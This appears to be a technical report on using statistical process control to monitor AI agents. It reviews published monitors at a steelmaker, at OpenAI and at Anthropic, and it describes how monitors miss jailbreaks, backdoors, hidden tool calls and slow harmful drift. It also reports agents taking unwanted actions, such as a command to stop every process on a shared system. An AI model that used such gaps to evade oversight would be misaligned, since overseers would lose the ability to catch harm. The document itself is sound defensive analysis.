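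In Kourti and MacGregor's reactor, the squared prediction error (SPE) of the process measurements rose as soon as deposits began to form, before any laboratory results on the plastic were available. T² on the retained components triggered an alarm later. The steelmaker Dofasco used this type of monitor on its casting machine.

The method also suits work that has a beginning and an end, as an agent's tasks do. MacGregor and Kourti studied 25 batches from an industrial reactor, each with ten variables measured at 83 points in time. The manufacturer had learned that two of the batches were bad from quality tests several hours after production. A model built from the 23 good batches flagged both bad ones early in their runs. This was a feasibility study, and they say that a reliable model usually needs more than 50 good batches. An agent's trajectories would be harder to compare because the tenth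 step of one refund task may have nothing in common with the tenth step of another.

### Variance and importance

A component that hardly varies can still matter. Suppose the retailer counts the refunds the agent announces and the refunds in the payment ledger. The two counts have a correlation of 0.999, and each has a day-to-day standard deviation of 1,000. If the agent tells 200 customers about refunds that never arrive, the announced count is 0.2 standard deviations too high. Like the new greeting, this adds 20 to the full T² but only 0.02 to the SPE, so the remedy for trivial alarms would also hide the 200 missing payments.

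Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, found that attacks such as jailbreaks and hidden backdoors produced their clearest signals inside language models in directions that hardly vary during normal use. Their monitor therefore gives those directions extra weight, but it flagged 12–16% of harmless inputs in the backdoor tests.

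The retailer can deal with the missing payments by making the gap a separate metric and dividing each metric by its tolerance, the largest change that people would accept. MacGregor and Kourti consider this type of scaling usually more meaningful than dividing by the standard deviation. If the tolerances are 20 missing refunds and 100 extra characters per message, the missing payments become a change of 10 units and the greeting a change of 0.03. Scaling affects which components are retained and how much each metric's error contributes to the SPE. It doesn't affect a T² that uses all the components, because dividing by the variances cancels out the scaling.

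Partial least squares (PLS) finds combinations of metrics that vary with a measured outcome, such as the audited error rate, whereas principal components capture variation in the metrics alone. With one outcome and standardised metrics, the first PLS combination weights each metric in proportion to its correlation with that outcome. If the correlations are 0.05 for tokens, 0.5 for repeated tool calls and 0.4 for failed ledger look-ups, tokens get a tenth of the weight of repeated tool calls, however much token use varies. The analyst then removes what this combination explains and looks for the next one.

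Kourti and MacGregor say that PLS reduces unnecessary alarms because it gives less weight to variables that vary a lot without affecting quality. In the reactor, three PLS combinations of the process measurements explained 90% of the variation in the plastic.

The refund agent's outcomes are much noisier. If its true error rate varies by 0.3 percentage points between ordinary days and the daily audit of 500 tasks adds sampling error of 0.88 points, even a metric that tracked the true rate perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.32 with the audited rate. Over 30 days, about four out of 48 irrelevant metrics would correlate at least that strongly by chance. The retailer should instead fit the model to individual audited tasks, which would give it 15,000 examples in a month. It should also keep an SPE chart, because PLS gives weight to the metrics that accompanied past errors, and a new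 type of failure may affect different ones.

### Dilution by irrelevant metrics

Each irrelevant metric in a multivariate monitor makes real changes harder to detect. When behaviour is normal, the average of Hotelling's T² equals the number of variables, so the alarm limit rises as variables are added. But a fault that affects two metrics raises T² by the same amount however many others are monitored.

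Suppose the retailer monitors two useful, uncorrelated metrics, and a fault moves one of them by four standard deviations. This adds 16 to T². The table shows what happens when the retailer adds 48 metrics that the fault does not affect and keeps the false alarm rate at 0.27%.

| | 2 metrics | 50 metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average T² on a normal day | 2 | 50 |
| Limit | 11.8 | 82.4 |
| Average T² during the fault | 18 | 66 |
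| Chance of an alarm each day | 76% | 11% |
| Average days to detect the fault | 1.3 | 9.4 |

Separate charts are less affected by dilution. If the retailer charted each of the 50 metrics separately and widened the limits to 4.04 standard deviations, the overall false alarm rate would still be 0.27%. The affected metric's chart would detect the fault on 48% of days, more than four times as often as T². T² works better when a fault changes the relationships between metrics or spreads across many of them.

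The retailer could therefore keep separate charts for the metrics most directly tied to harm and use T² on small groups of metrics that should move together. It can also use the simulated faults suggested earlier for testing single metrics to find which metrics belong in a group.

### Finding the variables behind an alarm

A T² alarm doesn't identify what went wrong. Bersimis and colleagues list four requirements for a multivariate monitor, the last of which is that it should help identify the problem.

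The usual method is a contribution plot, which divides the statistic among the variables and shows each one's share as a bar. For the SPE, a variable's contribution is its squared reconstruction error. When deposits built up in the first section of Kourti and MacGregor's reactor, the largest bars were for the temperature of the mixture leaving that section and the temperature of its coolant. An operator could infer that heat was not passing through the reactor wall properly and suspect deposits.

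These plots can also show large contributions from variables that have not changed, an error known as smearing. Suppose the refund tasks call for a normal number of record changes, but the agent makes three standard deviations more than usual, so the point is (0, 3). A model with one component reconstructs both values as 1.5. Both errors are 1.5 in size, so both contributions are 2.25, and the customers' requests appear to have contributed as much as the agent. The original values, 0 and 3, show that only the agent's number of changes was unusual.

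Fuentes-García, Maciá-Fernández and Camacho (2017), in *Evaluation of Diagnosis Methods in PCA-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, tested how common this problem is. They altered one to three variables in simulated data until T² or the SPE reached twice its limit, then compared the average contribution of the altered variables with that of the others. Squaring each variable's own deviation usually worked at least as well as three multivariate methods, including contribution plots. The main exception was the SPE when there were as many variables as observations. Data from a simulated yeast process gave similar results.

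Simple deviations would help less with the unfinished refunds, because the two values, 1.5 and −1.5, are unremarkable and several of the other eight metrics could easily be as far from average on the same day. The retailer should show investigators the original values next to the contributions and treat both as suggestions about where to look.

### Tests on agents and language models

Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, applied these ideas to agents. The monitor combines about 15 metrics into five scores, for capability, robustness, safety, human interaction and cost. It compares each score with its own moving average and all five together with a chi-squared limit. In simulated workflows where an agent drifted from its goal, the results were:

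| Method | Average detection time | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on each metric | 12.3 seconds | 4.5% |
| Moving averages only | 9.8 seconds | 2.8% |
| Joint distance only | 10.1 seconds | 3.1% |
| Both | 5.6 seconds | 0.9% |

The joint distance alone did no better than the moving averages alone. The combined result is hard to interpret because, if either test can raise an alarm, using both cannot produce fewer false positives than using one with the same settings. Some of the improvement must therefore come from different thresholds or a different way of counting alarms. The experiment used drift that was designed to be harmful, so it gives little information about how often the monitor would react to harmless changes in a real agent.

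Other studies calculate the same kind of distance from a language model's activations, which can have thousands of dimensions. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained a safety classifier on a restricted set of chats, then tested it on seven kinds of harmful behaviour missing from that set. They added a score for how far each chat's activations lay from those of safe training chats. They also tried perplexity, which is higher when a language model trained on safe chats assigns the text a lower probability. They set every threshold to wrongly flag 1% of familiar safe chats.

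| Monitor | Harmful chats detected | Harmless Swahili chats flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 38.8% | 0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With activation distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With activation distance, after adding 20 Swahili chats to its baseline | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The distance helped to detect harmful chats, but it also flagged harmless chats in unfamiliar languages. If 2% of the refund agent's customers began writing in Swahili, the retailer would get almost 1,000 false alarms a day until it updated the baseline. Perplexity provided most of the improvement in detection with far fewer of these false alarms.

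Even with the activation distance, the monitor missed more than 90% of examples of the behaviour most relevant to agents. It detected 2.7% of chats in which the assistant lied about missing or failed tools, up from 0.6% for the classifier alone, and 8.5% of chats in which it hid tool calls, up from 2.8%. Detection of jailbreaks rose from 46.3% to 64.7%.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one group of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. They built detectors from easy questions with the first group of names, then tested them on hard questions with names from either group. The activation distance averaged an AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. Detection was often almost perfect on arithmetic. On Llama, it was close to chance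 for questions about city populations and the sentiment of a text, even though the model had learned the faulty rules for those questions.

The faulty rule sometimes gives the correct answer. On those questions, the detector's AUROC for Mistral was 0.828, slightly higher than the 0.790 on questions where the rule changed the answer. The detector was therefore responding to the model's unusual processing, whether or not it led to a mistake. That could help a researcher looking for hidden rules, but many of the retailer's alarms would be about correct refunds. EleutherAI, which ran the study, called the results discouraging in *MAD research update 2* because a model could develop important abnormal behaviour that these methods did not reliably detect.

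Dilution also affects monitors that summarise a whole trajectory. A common method converts each step into an embedding and averages the embeddings. If one step in a ten-step trajectory is six standard deviations from normal and the steps are independent, the average is only 1.9 standard deviations from normal. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) found that standard outlier detectors performed poorly on such averages. Their best F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.69, while flagging every trajectory would have scored over 0.6.

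A detector that read the steps in order and compared them with the task scored 0.88–0.94. However, a language model had created the anomalies in this test by inserting steps that did not belong, such as a fairly harmless search for new apps during a request about phone service. The detector also flagged 86% of the trajectories in a collection of security failures and 92% of those in a collection of failed runs by teams of agents. Neither collection contained normal trajectories, so these results do not show how many false alarms the detector would raise while finding real failures.

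Helm and colleagues extend control charts to whole groups of agents, whose normal behaviour may itself change over time.

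## Baselines for agents that change over time

The refund agent's control limits come from 30 days of audits, which may soon stop reflecting how the agent works. Its model, instructions and tools can change, and so can customers' requests. Some agents also store notes from past tasks and use them in later ones.

Zwetsloot and colleagues describe a similar problem with a system that monitors escalator vibration. The company running it worried about how to update it as new escalators opened, maintenance policies changed and old machinery wore out.

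The right response depends on what has changed:

| Change | Example | What the retailer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Planned change | A new model version | Record it beforehand, compare the versions, then collect a new baseline |
| Learning | The agent stores a note about how a courier reports lost parcels | Accept the new behaviour if outcomes stay good |
| Workload shift | More people return gifts in January | Compare tasks of the same type, or compare with last January |
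| Decay | The agent's stored copy of the returns policy goes out of date | Repair it, and keep the bad days out of the baseline |

A control chart cannot separate these cases by itself, because each of them can move the plotted value in the same way.

### Five agents that learn from each other

Helm and colleagues simulated a group of agents whose normal behaviour keeps changing. Five agents, built on the small model GPT-4o mini, shared a pool of 50 questions. Forty had permanent answers, and the answers to the other ten changed with a probability of 4% per step. Each agent began with the answers to its own ten questions and received updates only for those. At every step, it asked another agent, chosen at random, five questions and could store the replies.

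Some groups stored a reply only when they had no answer yet. Their accuracy on the changing questions soon fell to about 20%, no better than chance. Other groups also stored newer replies and gave them more weight, and they stayed considerably more accurate.

To chart a group of agents over time, the researchers turned every response into an embedding and measured how much each agent's responses differed from every other agent's and from its own at other times. They then reduced these distances to one number per step, so that steps where the group behaved similarly had similar values.

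Fixed limits, calculated from steps 100 to 300, triggered repeated false alarms on a group that kept learning, because the plotted value drifted below the lower limit. Adaptive limits, recalculated at each step from the previous 200 steps, moved with the group and avoided most of these alarms.

The simulation was simple. Every agent could contact every other, and their work was looking up stored answers. The calculation also used later steps to position earlier ones, which a live monitor could not do.

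### How a lasting change disappears

Adaptive limits have a serious weakness, which Helm and colleagues prove as a lemma. After a lasting shift, once the window contains only values from after the shift, the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false alarm rate, however large the shift was. This happens because the chart compares today's value with the average and spread of the window, and adding the same amount to every value leaves that comparison unchanged.

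Before that point, the visible part of the shift shrinks steadily. After j checks it is:

visible shift = (1 − j/w) × δ

Here w is the length of the window and δ is the true shift.

Suppose the retailer recalculates its p-chart from the last 30 days, and the refund agent's error rate rises permanently from 4% to 5%. The table shows what happens on a typical run.

| Days of worse work in the window | Average in the window | Upper limit | Chance of an alarm that day |
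|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 6.6% | 5% |
| 15 | 4.5% | 7.3% | 1% |
| 30 | 5.0% | 7.9% | 0.3% |

More than half the time, the chart raises no alarm before its limits have adjusted to the change. The agent then makes 500 extra errors a day, at a cost of $2,000, and these fall within the chart's normal range. With fixed limits, the chance of an alarm would stay at 5% a day, and the alarm would take about three weeks on average.

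Slow decay is even harder to catch. If the error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, the average of the last 30 days lags by at most about 0.05 points. The chart will almost certainly not flag the rise, even though the rate goes from 4% to 5.2% in a year. A CUSUM has the same weakness if its baseline comes from a moving window.

A longer window covers more history but takes longer to adjust after a legitimate change. A shorter window gives a poor estimate of the spread. For normally distributed data, Helm and colleagues' formula gives three-sigma limits a false alarm rate of 0.3% with a window of 200 values, 0.6% with 30 and 3% with seven.

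### Delaying the update

Public health agencies often have to use short windows because they have little past data. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* describes a widely used family of charts for disease counts. One, C1, compares today's count with the previous seven days. Another, C2, also uses seven days but leaves a two-day gap between them and today. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* calls this gap a guard band.

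The gap keeps the start of an outbreak out of the baseline. Suppose the retailer receives 8, 12, 10, 10, 8, 12 and 10 complaints on seven ordinary days, followed by 14, 14 and 16. On the last day, C2's baseline is the seven ordinary days, so 16 is 3.7 standard deviations above average and triggers an alarm. C1's baseline includes the two days with 14 complaints, which raise both the average and the spread, so 16 is only 2.1 standard deviations above average and doesn't trigger an alarm.

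Industrial statisticians have proposed similar precautions, called *cautious learning*, in which an estimate stops updating when new data might bias it. Huberts, Goedhart and Does (2022), in *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning*, explain that updating a control chart's limits makes them more accurate, but including undetected faults in the update can make the chart worse. Capizzi and Masarotto (2020), in *Guaranteed in-control control chart performance with cautious parameter learning*, delayed the update and found that this detected real changes much better than widening the limits did.

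If the retailer left a 30-day gap between its 30-day baseline window and the current day, the rise to 5% would be measured against the old limits for a month. The chart would detect the rise about three times in four before any of the worse days entered the baseline, compared with less than half the time without the gap. The gap delays the worse days from entering the baseline but doesn't keep them out, and the chart also takes a month longer to adjust to a legitimate change.

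### The proposed trade-off

Helm and colleagues argue that a monitor cannot both accept legitimate learning and reliably catch harmful drift. Their argument can be set out in steps:

1. Fixed limits raise false alarms when legitimate learning moves the group far enough. (Proved, and seen in the simulation.)
2. Adaptive limits stop reacting to a lasting change once the window has passed it. (Proved for independent values and a change in the average alone.)
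3. A deliberate harmful change can also pass adaptive limits if it is slow enough. (Proved under further assumptions.)
4. So fixed limits fail to accommodate learning, and adaptive limits fail to provide security. (Follows from steps 1 and 3.)
5. No other monitoring procedure can achieve both aims against every adversary. (Conjectured.)

The trade-off theorem also includes the claim that each type of limit achieves the other aim, but its proof covers only the two failures, and the successes are less certain. If learning constantly sets off fixed limits, they would be little help in finding harmful drift, because staff could not tell which alarms mattered. Adaptive limits distinguish fast changes from slow ones, but harmful changes can be either, and legitimate learning can also raise an alarm if it happens suddenly.

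The proofs also assume that, in normal operation, the plotted values are independent and come from an unchanging distribution. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation does not satisfy this assumption, though they expect the results to extend to some kinds of dependent data.

### Standards that stay fixed

Both types of limit compare an agent's current behaviour with its past behaviour. A monitor can also compare current behaviour with correct outcomes, a standard that can stay fixed while the baseline changes.

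The simulation supports this reply. The groups that ignored newer answers settled into constant behaviour, so a chart of their behaviour would have looked stable while their accuracy collapsed. The groups that kept learning varied more in their behaviour and gave better answers. A chart of accuracy would have shown which groups were getting worse.

The simplest fixed standard is an absolute limit on harm. The retailer has already decided to tolerate an error rate of up to 4.9% and to act quickly at 6.6%. If the rate rises to 5% and later to 6%, the moving baseline may absorb each increase in turn. A monthly comparison with the original 4.9% boundary would still reveal the problem, because an average of 6% over 30 days of audits is more than five standard errors above it. The retailer should therefore never recalculate its boundaries just because it has updated its baseline.

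The other standard is a set of tasks with known answers, such as the 500 simulated requests the retailer could run every night. Because these tasks do not change with the season, they help separate changes in the agent from changes in its workload.

| Audited error rate | Score on fixed tasks | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Steady | Requests are harder, or a fault affects work outside the test |
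| Rises | Falls | The agent or one of its tools has become worse |
| Steady | Falls | The test answers are out of date, or the agent is worse at rare requests |
| Steady | Rises | The agent is better at rare requests, or its model saw the tasks in training |

Fixed standards weaken the trade-off for any harm that somebody measures. If the agent learns a better way to handle lost parcels, its error rate will not rise, however different its behaviour looks. Fixed standards do not disprove the conjecture, because an agent could do harm that neither the audits nor the tasks cover, or behave differently when it recognises a test. They also require someone to know the correct answers. In the simulation, the researchers knew every new answer as soon as it changed, whereas the retailer has to pay people to work out the answers.

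### When fixed tasks go stale

Known answers can become wrong when the rules change. Suppose the retailer extends its returns period from 30 to 60 days, and 40 of its 500 test tasks depend on the old rule. An agent that correctly follows the new rule will fail all 40, and its score will drop by up to eight percentage points, while an agent still using the old rule will keep its score and wrongly refuse real customers' returns.

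Public tests also become less useful over time because models can learn the tasks in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that this had increasingly contaminated a popular set of programming tasks, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. On SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

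OpenAI then audited the replacement and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests required details that weren't in the instructions, so they rejected correct programs. Others checked too little and passed incomplete ones.

A broken task does less damage when the retailer only wants to know whether its agent has changed. If a test wrongly rejects the same answer every night, the score stays steady. But if the agent switches to a different correct answer that the test rejects, an improvement looks like a decline, so someone should read the trajectories behind any large change in the score. Tasks that the agent nearly always passes are still useful because they can show that it has got worse.

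A test can also be unlike real work from the start. The memory bug in Anthropic's coding agent affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and the company's tests did not reproduce it at first. Fullscript, a health company, built its own test because public ones could not measure how agents handled its code and safety constraints (*Benchmarking the agents that write our code*).

The retailer can likewise draw its tasks from real requests, with customers' details removed, and replace 50 of the 500 every quarter. It should compare scores from before and after each replacement using only the 450 tasks that both versions share. Otherwise, an easier batch of new tasks could hide a decline.

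### Declaring what an update should change

A planned change gives the retailer an advantage because it knows the date and can say in advance what should be different. Usama and Qadir (2026) base a test on this in *Where Did the Update Go?*. Before training an update, the developer declares which inputs it should affect. After training, the old and new models answer the same questions, and any changed decision on an input outside the declared scope counts as leakage.

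Leakage was widespread in the experiments on multiple-choice questions. Extra training on medical questions changed 22.1% of the small model Qwen2.5-7B's answers on that subject and 9.9% of its answers on other subjects. Accuracy on the other subjects rose by 1.1 percentage points, so an ordinary test would have shown nothing wrong. But about 4.4% of the answers on those subjects had gone from wrong to right and 3.3% from right to wrong.

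A second update taught the model to file science and technology news under business. The update largely worked, but accuracy on everything else fell by 10.5 points. The business category had always been option C in training, so the model had partly learned to choose C. Shuffling the options in training reduced the leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%.

The retailer could use the same test after editing its instructions for shoe refunds. It would run both versions on copies of real requests, without letting the new version pay out any money, and count the decisions that differ on requests unrelated to shoes. If none of the first 451 differ, the retailer can be 95% confident that the edit changed at most 2% of such decisions. The 451 figure allows for checking the results after every request. If the retailer commits to the 2% limit beforehand, 172 requests are enough. The comparison needs no auditors,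 but it doesn't measure whether shoe refunds improved.

The retailer must also compare two runs of the old version on the same cases, because some decisions will differ by chance. In Usama and Qadir's tests, processing the same questions in different batches changed 0.7% of Qwen's multiple-choice answers. In open-ended chat, it changed the substance of 11–21% of responses, and no update could pass the test. The retailer should therefore compare refund amounts and approvals, not the wording of messages.

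Small leaks can add up over a series of updates. Usama and Qadir prove that the total change outside all declared scopes is at most the sum of the individual leaks. Twelve monthly updates that each leak 2% could therefore alter up to 24% of decisions that nobody meant to change. Comparing each version only with the one before would miss this buildup, so the retailer should also compare each version with the original.

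### Setting a new baseline after a release

When the retailer installs a new model version, it could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the date, the change and its expected effects. Avoid releasing anything else at the same time.
2. Send a random half of requests to the new version for two weeks, and divide the 500 daily audits equally between the two. Start with a smaller share if the new version could do serious damage.
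3. Compare the error rates. The standard error of the difference will be about half a percentage point, so a rise of 1.5 points should be clear but a rise of half a point will not be.
4. If the new version is acceptable, move all requests to it and collect a new baseline. Keep the absolute limits and the checks on individual actions running throughout.
5. Mark the release on the chart, and keep the old baseline and its limits visible beside the new ones.

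Anthropic's experience shows why the first step matters. Its three changes to Claude Code affected different groups of users on different dates, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. Anthropic now plans to gradually release any changes that might reduce quality, with a waiting period to observe them. It also says it will run a broad set of tests on each model every time it changes the agent's instructions.

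Frequent releases leave little time for stable monitoring. If the model changes every 90 days and a baseline takes 30 days to establish, the agent runs without settled limits a third of the time. Self-starting charts can begin after a handful of observations and update after each one that raises no alarm. Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that these charts depend heavily on the early observations and on assumptions that may be impossible to verify. The retailer could use one temporarily, provided someone later studies the full dataset.

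### Routine checks on the baseline

Some changes happen without a release, so the retailer should also keep comparing recent data with the baseline. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend updating the baseline with data that did not trigger alarms. Leaving out alarm days removes known problems, but it also removes some ordinary days that happened to have unusually bad results, so the new limits may be slightly too narrow.

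If the refund agent's average moves only from 4.0% to 4.2%, the difference doesn't matter in practice, and the retailer can keep its existing chart.

Suppose instead that the latest 30 days average 4.8%. This is more than three standard errors above the baseline but still within the acceptable range. The old p-chart will raise an alarm about once a month. The retailer should update the baseline if the cause is a permanent increase in complex requests. If the cause is an outdated copy of the returns policy, the retailer should replace the copy and keep the old baseline. The audited error rate is the same in both cases, so someone who knows the process has to find the cause before anyone changes the limits.

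Zwetsloot and colleagues do not specify how often to make these checks or which data to include. A monthly check would suit the retailer's 30-day baseline. Whoever approves a new baseline should record the reason and compare the new baseline with the first one as well as the latest, since a year of small, reasonable updates could otherwise move the average a long way.

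## Results from factories and from companies running AI agents

A steelmaker, a snack factory and two AI companies have published results from real monitors. To judge a monitor, a reader needs to know how many alarms it raised, how many were false and how many faults it missed. Most of these accounts leave out at least one of those numbers.

### Steel casting at Dofasco

The Canadian steelmaker Dofasco casts steel by pouring it into a water-cooled copper mould with no bottom. The outside hardens into a shell, and the machine draws the steel out while the centre is still liquid. If the shell tears, molten steel pours out beneath the mould. This is called a breakout, and it endangers workers and wrecks equipment. Operators can prevent one by slowing the machine, which gives the shell more time to harden, but they need to be warned early enough.

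*On-line industrial implementation of process monitoring/control applications using multivariate statistical technologies* (Dudzic and Zhang, 2004) describes a monitor for a casting machine at Dofasco. The monitor reduces 323 inputs, such as mould temperatures and cooling water flows, to ten principal components, and updates Hotelling's T² and the squared prediction error (SPE) more than once a second. Operators get a warning when either statistic reaches 80% of its limit and an alarm when either passes the limit, and they can then see which variables contributed most. The baseline came from over half a year of normal casting, and Dofasco needed six models to cover the machine's operating conditions.

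Dofasco installed the system on its first casting machine in April 1997. Over the next seven years, breakouts fell by about half compared with the machine's previous best year. Dofasco added a monitor to the second machine in February 2002 and credits it with helping to prevent four likely breakouts that year. A separate monitor for the start of casting helped to prevent one more in 2003.

Comparing against the best earlier year is cautious, since an average year would have had more breakouts. But Dofasco was also improving its process in other ways, and the published figures are percentages without counts. If, for example, the best year had four breakouts and the next seven averaged two, chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. The prevented breakouts are also uncertain, because once an operator slows the machine, nobody can find out whether the shell would have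 torn.

Dudzic and Zhang do not report how many alarms sounded or how many were false. They recommend choosing alarm limits to achieve a desired average run length, taking the costs into account, instead of starting from a standard probability.

The breakouts that the monitor missed are better documented. Zhang and Dudzic (2003), in *Industrial experience on process transition monitoring for continuous steel casting operation*, found that more than half of the few remaining breakouts happened during transitions, such as starting a cast or replacing the nozzle that feeds the mould. The main monitor could not detect these breakouts. Vaculik and Smyth (2003), in *Dofasco's Enhanced Monitoring System*, attribute 25% of breakouts to the start of casting alone. Dofasco therefore built separate models for these periods.

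Vaculik and Smyth also describe a breakout that occurred even though the monitor had detected the fault as it formed. A new temperature display, meant to help operators diagnose alarms, was not yet in service. Vaculik and Smyth do not say whether the operators had time to react. Anyone who reports the number of detected faults should therefore also report how many still ended in failure.

Zhang and Dudzic built a model of nozzle changes from more than 700 normal ones and tested it on 101 others in July 2003, without showing the alarms to operators. About six of the 101 changes triggered significant alarms. Zhang and Dudzic attribute these alarms to process upsets or poor procedure, but do not say how many they confirmed. They did confirm one earlier case, from April 2003, when T² exceeded its limit while an old nozzle was in use. Operators later found a hole in that nozzle, and the alarms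 stopped after they replaced it.

When a monitor runs silently, its alarms cannot change the outcome, so engineers can compare every alarm, and every period without one, with what happened next. The retailer could test a new monitor of small refund errors this way for a month. It should not test a monitor for address leaks this way, because staff would have to ignore alarms about serious harm.

### A potato chip fryer

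In *A digital pheromone-based approach for in-control/out-of-control classification*, Pestana and Brilhante (2026) studied a factory that fries potato chips in two-minute cycles. A sensor measures the oil temperature eight times per cycle. The target is 180°C, with a standard deviation of 4°C. Chip quality drops if the oil stays below 170°C or above 190°C.

Pestana and Brilhante first tried an ordinary Shewhart chart of each cycle's average temperature. It raised alarms on 2 January 2025, when the factory had no need to stop the line. They then required two successive averages beyond the same limit, which they calculated should cause a false alarm only once in 229 days. That rule also raised an alarm that day. They concluded that ordinary charts would stop production far more often than the factory's own rules did, though they give no count.

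They blame messy data, but the chart's setup can explain much of the problem. The factory runs 600 cycles a day, so even a perfect three-sigma chart would average 1.6 false alarms a day, whereas the factory stopped only ten times in four months.

Consecutive readings are also correlated, with a coefficient of 0.63. The usual formula assumes that the eight readings in a cycle are independent, and it gives limits of 175.8°C and 184.2°C. If the correlation fades steadily with time, the averages vary about 1.8 times as much as they would with independent readings. The chart would then flag around 60 ordinary cycles a day, and the two-in-a-row rule would raise about three false alarms a day.

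These limits are also much narrower than the temperature range the chips can tolerate. Pestana and Brilhante list the readings before nine of the stops, and in each case at least one cycle averaged more than 189°C. A single limit at 189°C would have caught all nine and, by the same rough model, raised a false alarm about once a week.

Their own method is modelled on how ants strengthen a trail by walking along it. It scores each cycle for high temperatures, wide swings and sudden changes, then adds the scores from the previous hour, giving recent ones more weight. Like a CUSUM, it responds to problems that build up. They report that it caught eight of the ten stops and raised one false alarm. But their results table is labelled March–April, and only five of the alarms they list fall in those months, so it is unclear how many of the stops tested the method on new data. The method also could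 not reliably predict when a stop would be needed.

### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use with a judge built on GPT-5.4 Thinking. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) summarises the company's account of the first five months. The judge reads the messages, the tool calls and the agent's internal reasoning within 30 minutes of the end of a session. It assigns a category and a severity level, and people review the suspicious cases.

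The judge read tens of millions of trajectories in that time. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming.

If "tens of millions" means 20 million, about one trajectory in 20,000 triggered a moderate alert, or seven a day. A monitor with the 0.27% false alarm rate of a three-sigma chart would have raised 54,000 false alarms on the same trajectories. Reviewers can easily handle seven alerts a day, but Tarre does not report how many they confirmed.

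The absence of top-severity alerts is reassuring only if the judge can recognise top-severity behaviour. By the rule of three, when the judge finds no cases, the 95% upper limit on the expected number of cases is about 3/s, where s is the share of such cases that the judge detects. That limit is about three if the judge detects 90% of cases, and 300 if it detects 1%. OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how often the judge misses misbehaviour in open-ended real work.

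The judge also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, and some they had not. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports, which Tarre does not give. With five reports, OpenAI could be 95% confident only that the judge catches at least 55% of such cases. It would need 59 reports to be equally confident that the judge catches at least 95%. Employees are also likely to report the most obvious misbehaviour, which should be the easiest for a judge to detect.

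The monitor has still been useful. One case led OpenAI to rewrite instructions that had encouraged unwanted behaviour, and similar incidents became less frequent.

Monitors also miss behaviour in traffic they don't cover. In March 2026, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was unmonitored. In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and their risks, estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The two figures cover different traffic, so they do not necessarily conflict.

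If harmful behaviour is equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic, the overall detection rate is the coverage multiplied by the judge's sensitivity. A judge that detects 90% of the harmful trajectories it reads would detect 68% of all harmful trajectories at 75% coverage, and 85% at 94% coverage. The true rate could be lower if the unmonitored traffic comes from unusual setups where harmful behaviour is more common.

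### Replaying past failures

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another monitor, which the company built after its staff began using a model that can work on a task for very long periods. The model took kinds of unwanted actions that pre-deployment tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access. The new monitor reads the whole trajectory as it develops and can pause a session until the user has examined it.

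OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. It did not publish counts. An agent may also behave differently in a replay, so a precise test would need to run each situation several times.

Others might dispute whether a missed action was low-severity. One missed action was a command to stop every program the agent had permission to stop on a shared computing system. It did no harm because it timed out. A grader who considered what the command could have done might have rated it higher, so a report should state whether its severity levels reflect actual or possible harm.

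Replays are good for checking that a known problem has been fixed, but they cannot show how often the monitor misses new kinds of misbehaviour, because they only test cases that somebody has already found.

### Anthropic's action classifier

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally needs the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, a classifier built on a language model checks the riskier actions instead and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage checks the flagged actions again. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports how often the classifier blocks safe actions and how often it allows dangerous ones.

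| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 simulated attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but lets through more of the dangerous actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, using the first stage alone would stop one extra dangerous action for roughly every 780 extra harmless actions it blocked.

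The right balance depends on how much a false block disrupts the work, and Anthropic has kept that disruption small. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task. The system calls in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would take 5,000 harmless actions on average before reaching 20 false blocks. The same classifier would have been far more disruptive if each block had stopped the session.

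The 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. The test included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. It left out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may miss more often. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

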